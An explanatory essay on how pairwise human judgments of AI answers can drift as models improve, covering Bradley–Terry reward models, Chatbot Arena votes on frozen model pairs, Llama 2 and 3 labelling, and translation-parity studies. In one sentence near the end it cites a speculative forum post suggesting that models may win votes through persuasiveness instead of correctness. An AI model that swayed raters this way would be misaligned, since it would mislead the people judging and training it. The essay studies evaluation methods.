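# Why pairwise judgments of AI outputs can drift as the outputs improve

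## Pairwise labels and the case for their stability

Paired comparison is a method for measuring qualities that have no natural unit, such as the taste of a roast, the quality of a school essay or the helpfulness of an answer. A person picks which of two items has more of the quality, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a score for each item. The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out much of the theory in the 1920s. AI developers adopted the method because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

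In AI training, a pairwise label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person, called the rater, preferred. The answers come from the policy, which is the model being trained. Sometimes a second language model, called an LLM judge, does the rater's job.

Pairwise labels have a reputation for stability. A rater who scores answers out of seven may grow stricter over the months, so a 5 in June doesn't mean the same as a 5 in January. A rater who only compares answers can grow just as strict, but the added strictness applies equally to both answers and cancels out. This argument is mathematically correct, but it covers fewer kinds of drift than people tend to assume.

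### How a choice becomes a score

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on training language models with human feedback, describes how raters usually compare answers. The rater reads a prompt and two answers, then marks a preference on a short scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Some scales have a tie in the middle, but an early one from Anthropic had eight points and no tie. Developers mostly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer the rater preferred.

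Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method into modern machine learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which they trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Their contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and typically took three to five seconds to answer. They could pick a clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. An "equal" counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers dropped the pairs that a contractor declined to compare.

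A reward model turns these labels into scores. It is a neural network that takes in an answer and puts out a single number, and most developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To fit the network, the developer computes this probability for every labelled pair and applies a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice. If A leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. Training lowers the total penalty by raising winners' scores and lowering losers' scores until the predicted odds match the recorded choices as closely as the network allows. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10%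 chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted choices. Because comparisons left the overall level of their rewards undetermined, Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to average zero.

The developer then trains the policy to produce answers with higher scores, samples new answers from it, and has raters label those. Each cycle is a labelling round. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the game of Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. Language-model developers repeat the cycle for much the same reason. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, and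 cites 14 stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2. Raters labelling the last batch therefore see a different kind of answer from those labelling the first.

### Why a moving standard drops out

Let qA and qB be the quality a rater sees in answers A and B, and let s be the rater's standard at time t. On a 1-to-7 scale, the rater gives A roughly qA − s and B roughly qB − s. Suppose that in January s is zero, and the rater gives A a 6 and B a 5. By June the rater has read hundreds of better answers and s has risen to 1, so the same two answers get a 5 and a 4. If the policy has also improved by one point over those months, its average rating stays flat and the developer sees no progress.

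In a comparison the rater reports only which answer is ahead, and that depends on the difference:

(qA − s) − (qB − s) = qA − qB

A pairwise label does not depend on the standard. A change in s that raises or lowers both answers equally, called a common shift, cannot alter the label, however large the shift is.

Thurstone observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that a person who looks at two samples of handwriting "in a mood slightly more generous and tolerant than ordinarily" will see both as a little better than usual. He treated this as a correlation between the two impressions and didn't subtract it out, but researchers studying British exams later did. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, describes how exam boards used to check one another's grading by having examiners fix their own board's grade boundary in mind, then decide whether another board's scripts fell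 above or below it. A lenient examiner would pass two scripts that a severe one would fail, even if both agreed about which script was better. But Bramley writes that "the judges' internal standards 'cancel out' in the paired comparison judgement." He remarks that most discussions of the method make this claim and few spell it out. In his proof, which follows a 1978 paper by David Andrich, an examiner's impression of a script is its true position, minus the examiner's severity, plus random error. Subtracting the examiner's impression of one script from their impression of another removes the severity.

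Bradley and Terry published their version in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley credits the same formula to Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it in 1929 to rank chess players. He also notes that it gives nearly the same results as Thurstone's model, which uses a bell curve instead of a logistic one. Both models place all the items on a single line and depend only on the distances between them.

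Machine-learning researchers adopted the argument along with the formula. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) warns that people who rate animations on a numerical scale are subject to "drift, where the scale varies over time", and recommends comparisons instead. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) likewise says that a participant's rating scale can change from day to day, even after careful training. Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". For dialogue systems, *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that a comparison is local and "does not require the user to have global consistency". More recently, *GenArena* (2026), which uses an LLM judge to compare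 generated images, adopts comparisons to avoid "calibration drift".

The evidence for these statements is weaker than their confident wording suggests. Christiano and colleagues were reporting their experience. Their only experiment testing comparisons against scores used a simulated rater with perfect access to the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, and neither method was consistently better on Atari. A simulated rater's judgments don't vary with mood, so that result has no bearing on drift.

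Human data support part of the case. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality using both ratings and pairwise comparisons. On the five-point rating scale, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the very top or bottom ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Comparisons remove most of the harm caused by these large differences in how people use a scale. Annotators' correlations with the group's ranking were also somewhat higher with comparisons (0.78 to 0.92) than with ratings (0.71 to 0.87). But these figures describe differences between people and don't track any one person over time.

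*Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports that comparisons were 4.5 times less noisy than absolute scores, even though they picked the better of two closely matched answers only 55% of the time. A developer can average out noise by collecting more labels, but this doesn't correct drift, because a rater whose priorities have changed will keep applying the new ones.

Canceling out the standard also removes any information about absolute quality. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of how to evaluate computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a "poor" method that beats a "very poor" one by a wide margin. The comparison shows that one method won decisively, but not that both are bad.

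### What the cancellation leaves untouched

So far each answer has had one quantity, its quality. Real answers have many properties, and a rater has to trade them off. The entry *Bradley Terry model* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes an extension by A. Springall in which the logarithm of an item's strength, which plays the part of the score above, is a weighted sum of measured attributes. Applied to a rater at time t, with k running over attributes such as accuracy, length and tone, it becomes:

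qA = w1(t)·xA1 + w2(t)·xA2 + … − s(t)

qA − qB = w1(t)·(xA1 − xB1) + w2(t)·(xA2 − xB2) + …

Each x is the amount of an attribute in an answer. Each w is an attribute weight, which is how much a given difference in that attribute moves the rater's choice. The standard s(t) drops out as before, but the weights remain, and they depend on t.

In a hypothetical case, answer A is one unit more accurate than answer B, and B is one unit longer. The rater initially gives accuracy a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0.5.

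| What changes | A's lead in accuracy | A's lead in length | Weights (accuracy, length) | Score difference | Chance the rater picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −1 | 2, 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Standard rises by 3 (common shift) | 1 | −1 | 2, 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| New pair, equally accurate (mix change) | 0 | −1 | 2, 0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Same pair, new weights (weight change) | 1 | −1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 50% |

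A mix change is a shift in how the compared pairs differ, while the rater's attribute weights stay the same. As the policy improves, both answers may get the facts right, and the rater then chooses by length where they used to choose by accuracy. If the rater saw the January pair again, they would give the same verdict as in January, but the new labels favor length more often than the old ones did.

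In a weight change, the attribute weights themselves change, so the January pair gets a different verdict in June, or the same verdict less reliably.

The phrase "rising standards" obscures this distinction. In the algebra, a higher standard lowers every answer's score by the same amount, but people rarely become stricter in that way. They become stricter about particular flaws. For example, a rater who has been caught out by a few invented citations starts to check citations and marks down answers that contain bad ones. Most people would say that rater's standards are higher. But when only one answer in a pair contains bad citations, the penalty applies only to that answer, so it is a weight change and does not cancel out of the comparison.

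In exam research, Bramley allows examiners to differ in severity but requires them to share a conception of what makes a script better. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, likewise assume that individual biases cancel out, provided the judges share criteria. Their 23 teachers and examiners ranked 564 geography essays with a reliability of 0.97, so the condition can hold well. The exercise lasted fifteen days, and the essays did not improve during that time.

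Bradley's chapter contains an example of the condition failing. Two judges tasted pork from pigs on three diets, and each judge compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred the second and third diets, which won seven comparisons each, while the first diet won one. The second judge preferred the first diet, which won seven comparisons, while the other two won five and three. The pooled results show almost no difference between the diets, but the test for disagreement between the judges is significant. Being harsh or lenient about pork in general would not have changed either judge's results, so the judges disagreed about what makes pork good. A single judge who had the first judge's priorities at one tasting and the second judge's at a later one would produce the same results.

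If a rater tends to favour whatever appears on the left, only the left-hand answer gets a bonus, so the subtraction does not cancel it. This position bias comes from how the answers are presented rather than from either answer. *GenArena* relies on comparisons to remove another kind of error, but guards against this one by running every comparison twice with the images swapped and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict.

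How an answer is judged can also depend on the answer beside it. Thurstone worried about contrast, in which an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse. He guessed that the effect would be slight for complicated things like handwriting and assumed it was zero in his simpler equations, but he said the guess still needed to be tested by experiment.

The general form of his assumption is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Suppose a café sells only coffee and tea, and two customers choose coffee for every one who chooses tea. The café then adds juice. Some customers switch to juice, but if the rule holds, those who still choose coffee or tea divide two to one. The Bradley–Terry model builds in this rule, which accounts for much of the model's usefulness. If A beats C by odds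 of three to one, and B beats C by three to two, then A must beat B by two to one, even though nobody compared them. Decoys, which are options clearly worse than one alternative but not the other, can make the rule fail. The model also treats each judgment as independent of the ones before it, which Bramley finds implausible for exam scripts because examiners remember what they have read.

In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course as his book, Lambert states flatly that preferences depend on context and drift during and after labelling, but he does not say how large the effect is. His claim is compatible with the cancellation argument, because a label can be immune to a common shift and still change in what it rewards.

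It is therefore still unclear how much the other terms change as the policy improves. These terms are the mix of differences in the pairs, the weights raters give those differences, and the effects of neighbouring answers and screen position. In an ordinary training run, they can all change at once. Separating them requires people to keep judging answers from models that stay fixed. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, provided such judgments in 2023 and 2024.

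## Votes on unchanged model pairs, 2023 to 2024

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor then picks the better answer, declares a tie, or clicks "both are bad", and only afterwards learns which models wrote the answers. Picking a winner or declaring a tie is a comparison between the two answers, but clicking "both are bad" requires judging them against some idea of an acceptable answer. The site, later renamed LMArena, describes this option as the case where both responses "aren't up to your standards".

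For more than a year, the site collected absolute and relative verdicts on the same kinds of answers from the same public, and many of the models never changed in that time. In the preprint *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these votes to test whether people's standards rise and whether their comparisons hold steady when that happens. Their study is the strongest evidence so far that both are true.

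### Following each pair separately

Chen and colleagues started with a public log of about 1.8 million votes and kept the 1,260,967 from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were frozen. A frozen model is either a dated version that its vendor publishes as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, or an open model with a single published set of weights, such as llama-2-70b-chat. They excluded names like gemini-pro, which can refer to different models from month to month. That left 2,231 model pairs.

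Averaging these votes month by month would mislead, because the site kept adding and retiring models. Suppose voters reject both answers from pair X 10% of the time in January and 12% in February, and both answers from pair Y 30% of the time in February and 32% in March. If the site shows only X in January, X and Y equally in February, and only Y in March, the monthly averages are 10%, 21% and 32%. Voters would seem to be getting harsher by 11 points a month, even though the rejection rate for each pair rose by only 2 points.

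Pair fixed effects solve this problem by giving every pair its own baseline:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = baseline of that pair + β × months since May 2023

The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so β depends only on how verdicts on the same pair change over time. In the example, β is 2.

The researchers then ran the same regression on whether the stronger model won, using only decisive votes (those for A or B). They measured strength by a Bradley–Terry rating fitted to the whole period, which is reasonable for models that don't change. They put the ratings on chess's Elo scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, and left out pairs less than 20 points apart.

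If voters raise their standards equally for all answers, the better answer in a pair will fall short more often, and "both are bad" votes will increase. Which answer wins should not change, because a higher standard for both doesn't affect how they compare with each other.

### Harsher verdicts, same winners

The results match that prediction closely, at least in 2024. The table gives the monthly change, in percentage points, for the same frozen pair, with standard errors in brackets. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

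| Outcome | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 (0.18) | +1.91 (0.23) |
| One answer wins | −1.62 (0.14) | −1.96 (0.16) |
| Tie | −0.09 (0.22) | +0.05 (0.29) |
| Stronger model wins, among decisive votes | +0.13 (0.13) | 0.00 (0.13) |

"Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. The rise also appears without any regression. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

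The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed at about two-thirds during the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data. The 95% interval for the total change in its share is −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. A drift of a point or so in which model voters chose could have gone undetected, but a drift close to the size of the change in their standards would have shown up.

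Harsher votes don't have to come from harsher voters. People may have asked harder questions, vendors may have served the same model with different settings, and the site changed its interface many times. Chen and colleagues tested each of these:

- **Prompts:** The trend was +1.63 points a month with controls for the prompt's language, content and difficulty, and +1.30 on easy English prompts.
- **Serving:** It was +1.41 for pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models, and +1.16 for pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length.
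- **Interface:** Within the periods between changes to the voting page, it was between +1.03 and +2.61, depending on how finely the researchers divided the periods.

Prompts are the hardest of the three to rule out because the log has their tags but not their text. Under the researchers' preferred assumptions, unrecorded features of the prompts could fully explain the trend only if they biased it 36 times as strongly as the recorded ones. That figure drops to 2.7 if prompts account for much more of the voting than the recorded features do. Harder questions could therefore account for some of the 1.71, but probably not most of it.

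Across the whole site, the rising standard almost exactly offset the models' progress. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

### Returning voters and newcomers

If enthusiasts came to the site first and sceptics later, verdicts would get harsher even though nobody had changed their mind. To check this, Chen and colleagues followed individual voters, using identifiers the site derives from network addresses. Among the 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month (SE 0.13). When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, but this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes and is less certain (SE 0.68). A household or an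 office can share an address, so one identifier may cover several people.

Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. In each identifier's first recorded vote, the chance of rejecting both answers from the same model pair rose by 1.25 percentage points (SE 0.13) for every month later the identifier appeared. These voters had no recorded history on the site, so they seem to have arrived with a higher standard, perhaps from using ChatGPT or its competitors. The site may also have attracted different kinds of people over time.

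Chen and colleagues explain both results with adaptation-level theory, which the American psychologist Harry Helson developed from experiments on vision. Working in a darkroom under red light, Helson noticed that the glowing end of his cigarette looked green. He came to think that people judge a stimulus against an internal reference, the adaptation level, which depends on their past experience. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* (Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer, 2020) describes this level as a weighted geometric mean of past stimuli in which recent ones count for more. As the average rises, the same stimulus seems smaller, an effect that *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* calls contrast. For Arena, the theory implies that an unchanged model will look worse as people get used to better ones.

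A long-run average should barely move after one more encounter, and Arena offers a good test of this because the site chooses which models a visitor sees. Votes were no harsher right after a battle that included a strong model. For every extra 100 rating points in the better model of the previous battle, the chance of a "both are bad" vote changed by −0.11 percentage points (SE 0.09). Comparing each voter only with themselves gave −0.25 (SE 0.09), meaning that people voted slightly less harshly after seeing a stronger model.

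The slow version of the theory fits the data, but the data can't establish it. The average rating of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.99 with the date, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit just as well. The arrivals of new top models don't establish it either, because rejections rose by 5.0 points when one version of GPT-4o appeared and fell by 1.3 points when a version of GPT-4 Turbo did.

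Adaptation also doesn't guarantee that the reference will cancel out of a comparison. In the model that Hellström and colleagues use for stimuli presented one after the other, people blend each stimulus with a reference level before comparing them. If x1 and x2 are the two stimuli, s1 and s2 the weights they receive, and R a shared reference, then, leaving out scale and response bias:

perceived difference = s1·x1 − s2·x2 + (s2 − s1)·R

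The reference R cancels out only if the two weights are equal. If the second stimulus gets more weight, a rising reference tilts the judgment towards the first. The experiments in that study used bursts of noise and flashes of light, so the result may not apply to reading two long answers. But Arena's flat trend is weak evidence against such an effect. If the stronger model appears equally often in each position, the tilt helps it about as often as it hurts it, and its pooled share of votes hardly changes.

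### A drift that the models share

If voters had raised their standards, they should have judged every model more harshly over the same period. Chen and colleagues tested this on the eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes in pairs that included them, and the average trend across all eighteen was +1.40 points a month. A developer tracking any of the seventeen would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

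For each model, the researchers then estimated how much harsher voters became each month, using only pairs that did not include that model. Subtracting those monthly amounts from the verdicts on the model's own pairs cut the average trend from +1.40 to +0.19. Three models kept a significant upward trend, and one had a significant downward trend. This procedure, called re-anchoring, works because the other models' pairs measure the drift independently of the model being tested. It also suggests a use for saved answers that people judge again in later rounds.

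The result fits a common shift, but a weight change could also produce it. Chen and colleagues point out that a vote doesn't show whether the voter's threshold rose or the voter looked more closely and found more flaws. Checking more closely for one kind of flaw, such as invented citations, is a weight change. If every model in 2023 had that flaw at about the same rate, rejections would rise for all of them together, and re-anchoring would remove the rise just as it removes a common shift.

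Researchers in speech synthesis have seen a similar split between levels and rankings. They usually ask listeners to rate recordings from 1 to 5 and report the average, called the mean opinion score. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate leading systems from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones, and found that the old systems' scores had fallen by a full point. A later study by the same researchers concluded that the score behaves like a relative measure because it depends on which other systems are in the test, according to ADAPT's summary, *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*.

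Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, had 304 listeners rate samples from 187 systems, most of them from competitions held between 2008 and 2020. Average ratings differed from the originals by as much as 0.77 points on the five-point scale, but within each competition the new ranking correlated with the old one at between 0.89 and 0.98. These rankings came from ratings rather than pairwise choices, and the systems ranged from very poor to nearly human, which made their order easy to reproduce. The results support the idea that rankings are more stable over time than average ratings, but they provide little evidence about pairs of similar quality.

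### The unsettled first months

The trend was flat in 2024 but not earlier in the Arena record. Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately and found that the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December 2023 onward, it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level.

The table does not show this drop. Voters cast 92% of the frozen-pair votes in 2024, so the straight line fitted to the whole period mostly follows that year, and its slope is positive (+0.13) despite the early fall. About 59,000 of the 646,000 decisive votes in the analysis date from 2023.

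A lasting fall of around 5 points would matter if it were real. In a Bradley–Terry model, going from a 72% chance of winning to 67% shrinks the gap between two scores by about a quarter. Voters might have become less able to tell the models apart, or they might have begun to reward something that the weaker models did well. The fall could also be an accident of limited data, since the votes in those months covered a small set of early models and few pairs lasted long enough for a direct comparison between May 2023 and the following year. The study can't establish which explanation is right, and "comparisons held steady" fairly describes only the period after the fall.

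### Later evidence from Arena

The log ends in August 2024. The study is recent, and no one seems to have independently replicated it yet. The closest thing to a follow-up is LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025. LMArena fixed the score of one unchanged model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and measured every other model relative to it. The other models' scores still moved over time.

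Changing tastes are one possible cause, but the site had also launched a new interface on 27 May that let visitors continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then answered, both with the previous winner's answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds, and including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models. However, LMArena found that the influence of style on votes was "fairly stable", which agrees with the flat trend of 2024, though over a much shorter period. The release includes the full conversations and the "both are bad" votes, so researchers could examine the answers that people voted on.

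Others doubt that an Arena win still means what it used to. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that old comparisons stop representing present performance as prompts change and the site retires models. Their concern is with changes in the prompts and models, not in the voters. A speculative forum post, *What is LMArena actually measuring*, suggests that from about 2025 models may have become persuasive enough for votes to track persuasion over correctness. The frozen-pair study can't test this because its data end too early.

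### What a steady winner can hide

Even within 2024, voters' preferences could have changed in ways that matter for training while the share of wins stayed flat. Suppose the stronger model leads by 0.3 units in accuracy and 0.3 in length. If a voter gives accuracy a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0.5, the score difference is 0.75 and the voter picks the stronger model 68% of the time. Weights of 1 and 1.5 give the same difference and the same share of wins. A leaderboard wouldn't change, but a reward model fitted to the second set of votes would give length more weight than accuracy.

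The log has no answer text, so Chen and colleagues couldn't look for a change of this kind in the content of the answers. It records the length of each answer, which they used to check that models had stayed the same, but they didn't estimate how much length affected the choice of winner. They acknowledge that a pooled share can hide opposite changes, with the stronger model winning a larger share of votes in some pairs and a smaller share in others. Their within-voter tests all concern "both are bad" votes, so the evidence that choices between answers held steady comes from the whole crowd, whose membership was changing.

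Arena voters could also choose "both are bad", an option paid raters often lack. As these votes rose, decisive votes fell, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes could stay at two-thirds only if the votes that disappeared had also split about two to one. Chen and colleagues note that a rising threshold doesn't by itself guarantee this. A rater who dislikes both answers but has to choose one still produces a label, whereas Arena's decisive votes include no such forced choices.

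Votes on frozen models differ from training labels most in the size of the gap between the two answers. The gap between two frozen models stays the same, apart from variation due to the prompts they receive. In a labelling round, both answers often come from the same policy, and they tend to become more alike as the policy improves. If a change in a rater's priorities takes 0.3 off answer A's lead, a lead of 0.7 shrinks enough to lower A's chance of winning from 67% to 60%, and A remains the favourite. With a lead of 0.1, the same change lowers A's chance from 52% to 45%, and most labels now favour the other answer. Chen and colleagues left the closest pairs out of their test of the winner, and those pairs accounted for roughly a fifth of all decisive votes.

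## What decides a comparison when answers become equally fluent

Early language models often produced garbled sentences, so a rater could settle many comparisons by picking the answer that read properly. Once both answers read properly, the choice depends on their remaining differences, which may be in accuracy, friendliness or just length. This is a mix change, since the answers being compared have changed while the rater values fluency as much as before.

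### A worked example

Suppose a rater cares about two properties, fluency and length, and cares much more about fluency. Let F be answer A's lead over answer B in fluency, and L its lead in length. Then:

preference for A = 1.0 × F + 0.3 × L + noise

The rater picks A when the total is above zero. The noise stands for lapses of attention and anything else that varies from one judgment to the next. All three terms follow independent bell curves centred on zero, so the longer answer is no more likely to be the more fluent one. The standard deviation is 1 for the length gap and 0.5 for the noise.

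In the first labelling round the policy is erratic, and the fluency gap also has a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the total is 1.0² + 0.3² + 0.5² = 1.34, which makes its standard deviation 1.16. The correlation between the fluency gap and the rater's preference is therefore 1.0 / 1.16 = 0.86. Two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability:

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

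The more fluent answer wins when the fluency gap and the preference have the same sign, which happens 83.2% of the time. The correlation between the length gap and the preference is 0.3 / 1.16 = 0.26, and the longer answer wins 58.3% of the time.

Several rounds later, the policy writes well almost every time, and the standard deviation of the fluency gap has fallen to 0.2. With everything else unchanged, the same calculation gives the right-hand column.

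| | First round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the fluency gap | 1 | 0.2 |
| Rater's weights (fluency, length) | 1.0, 0.3 | 1.0, 0.3 |
| More fluent answer wins | 83.2% | 60.5% |
| Longer answer wins | 58.3% | 66.2% |
| Length's share of the variance, leaving out noise | 8% | 69% |
| More fluent answer wins when it is also the shorter one | 75% | 44% |
| Two raters with these weights agree | 80% | 61% |

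A property's influence on the labels is its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the gap between the two answers on that property. Fluency's influence falls from 1.0 × 1 = 1.0 to 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2, while length's stays at 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Length becomes the stronger influence once the standard deviation of the fluency gap drops below 0.3.

Fluency and length conflict in half of all pairs, where the more fluent answer is shorter. The more fluent answer wins three-quarters of these pairs in the first round but loses most of them in the later round. Someone who read only the labels would think the rater had come to prefer length to fluency.

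But if a pair saved from the first round has A ahead by one unit of fluency and behind by one unit of length, the rater picks A 92% of the time in either round.

The later labels are also less consistent. Noise accounts for 19% of the total variance in the first round and 66% in the later one, so by then even two raters with identical priorities often disagree. Real pairs are more complicated, because length may correlate with accuracy and differences in length can shrink too. If training made every answer equally long, a third property would start to decide the close pairs.

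### What a perfect reward model would learn

Those win rates are less alarming than they sound, because a reward model learns from individual pairs rather than from win rates. For any given pair, the rater's choice depends on the two gaps in the same way in both rounds. Only the frequency of each kind of pair has changed, a situation statisticians call covariate shift.

A reward model that measured fluency and length without error would therefore recover the same weights from either set of labels, with fluency counting for a little over three times as much as length. Even in the later round, some pairs have a visible fluency gap, and the more fluent answer wins those as reliably as before. On this view, a change in the mix of pairs is harmless, and the developer shouldn't correct the labels, because they accurately record what the rater wants.

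This defence is correct, but when the fluency gaps are small, each label provides less information about how much fluency matters. In the example, a developer who used only later labels would need roughly four times as many to estimate the weight on fluency with the same precision, although the weight on length would become easier to estimate. Keeping the first-round labels solves most of this problem, because they come from pairs with wider fluency gaps.

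The phrase "without error" is hard to satisfy. Length is easy to count, but a reward model has to estimate accuracy, and even fluency, from the text, and its estimates are imperfect.

### Fourteen weeks of Llama 2 labels

Meta's *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually detailed record of how labels changed during a training run, covering 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, and had to choose one. They then marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better / unsure".

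Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs in the "negligibly better / unsure" category rose "dramatically", and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues say this happened because the model improved, leaving annotators to choose between two equally good answers. But over the same weeks, Meta also brought in more annotators and asked them to move from simple prompts to complex ones, and the average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). New annotators, harder prompts and longer answers could each make people less sure of a choice. The shift in ratings is good evidence that differences became harder to see, but it doesn't show which properties decided the close pairs.

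The reward models offer a clue about how much those close pairs contain. Meta set aside 1,000 examples from each batch and checked how often the helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as the annotator:

| Annotator's rating of the preferred answer | Reward model agrees |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% |

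Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the model could predict very little about the closest pairs. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to annotators' subjectivity and their reliance on "nuanced details". Much of this unpredictability may be the kind of noise that grows in the worked example.

Meta's safety labels come closer to isolating a single property. Annotators judged only one answer safe in 18% of pairs, both safe in 47%, and both unsafe in 35%. The safety reward model matched the annotator's choice 94% of the time when only one answer was safe, but 57% when both were safe and 60% when neither was. Meta had removed every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so the first group looks more consistent than people's real choices. Even so, a difference in safety could decide only the first group. As a policy learns to avoid unsafe answers, more of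 its pairs should end up in the both-safe group.

Touvron and colleagues found a more direct example in a separate test of Llama 2 against ChatGPT. On some factual questions, both models answered correctly and annotators chose Llama 2's answer for its style. They don't say how common these cases were. An annotator who puts accuracy far above style would make the same choice, since accuracy was tied.

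### Harder prompts and discarded pairs

Unlike most developers, Meta used the strength of each preference when it trained Llama 2's reward models. It added a margin to the training penalty, so the reward model had to score two answers further apart when the annotator's preference was strong. The effect was small. With the larger of two margins, accuracy on the "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, and accuracy on the closest pairs fell from 54.5% to 54.3%.

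A year later, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training and several measures that preserved clear differences between answers. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex and aimed them at areas where it still lagged. The two answers to each prompt came from different models, some trained on different data or with different strengths, such as coding. Annotators could also edit the winning answer to produce a third that ranked above both. Meta trained only on pairs whose winner was rated "better" or "significantly better".

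Harder prompts bring back real differences in competence. In the worked example, they widen the fluency gap again. This works only if the rater can see the difference. If two long proofs differ only in a faulty step that the rater misses, the difference in accuracy doesn't affect the label. Sampling from different models widens gaps of every kind, including style. Editing creates a gap in whatever the editor chose to fix.

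Discarding close pairs removes a lot of noise, but it doesn't restore the earlier balance between fluency and length. Suppose the developer in the worked example keeps only the half of the later pairs with the strongest preferences. The more fluent answer now wins about 66% of them, up from 60.5%, and the longer answer wins about 75%, up from 66.2%. Both rates rise because there is less noise, but length still influences the judgments more than fluency does.

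*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports that Meta used different sets of labels for different training steps. Meta trained the reward model on labels from all the rounds so far, including the early pairs with their wide gaps. It then trained the policy on only the latest batches, using direct preference optimization, a method that adjusts the policy on labelled pairs without consulting a reward model. This was reasonable because the latest pairs most resemble the policy's current outputs, but it meant that this step depended mainly on the newest mix of differences.

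No developer seems to have published a similar batch-by-batch record for a model from 2025 or 2026. Machine translation researchers have faced the same problem for longer and have tested what raters miss.

### What single sentences hid in machine translation

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference between the machine and professional translators. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that this method hid a difference.

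They had professional translators compare the same system's output with the human translations, sometimes one sentence at a time and sometimes a whole article. Four of the translators also saw the Chinese original and chose the version that conveyed its meaning better. Another four saw only the two English versions and chose the better English. The table shows how often they preferred the human translation, leaving out ties.

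| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

The 46% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In the other three cells, the preference for the human translation is significant.

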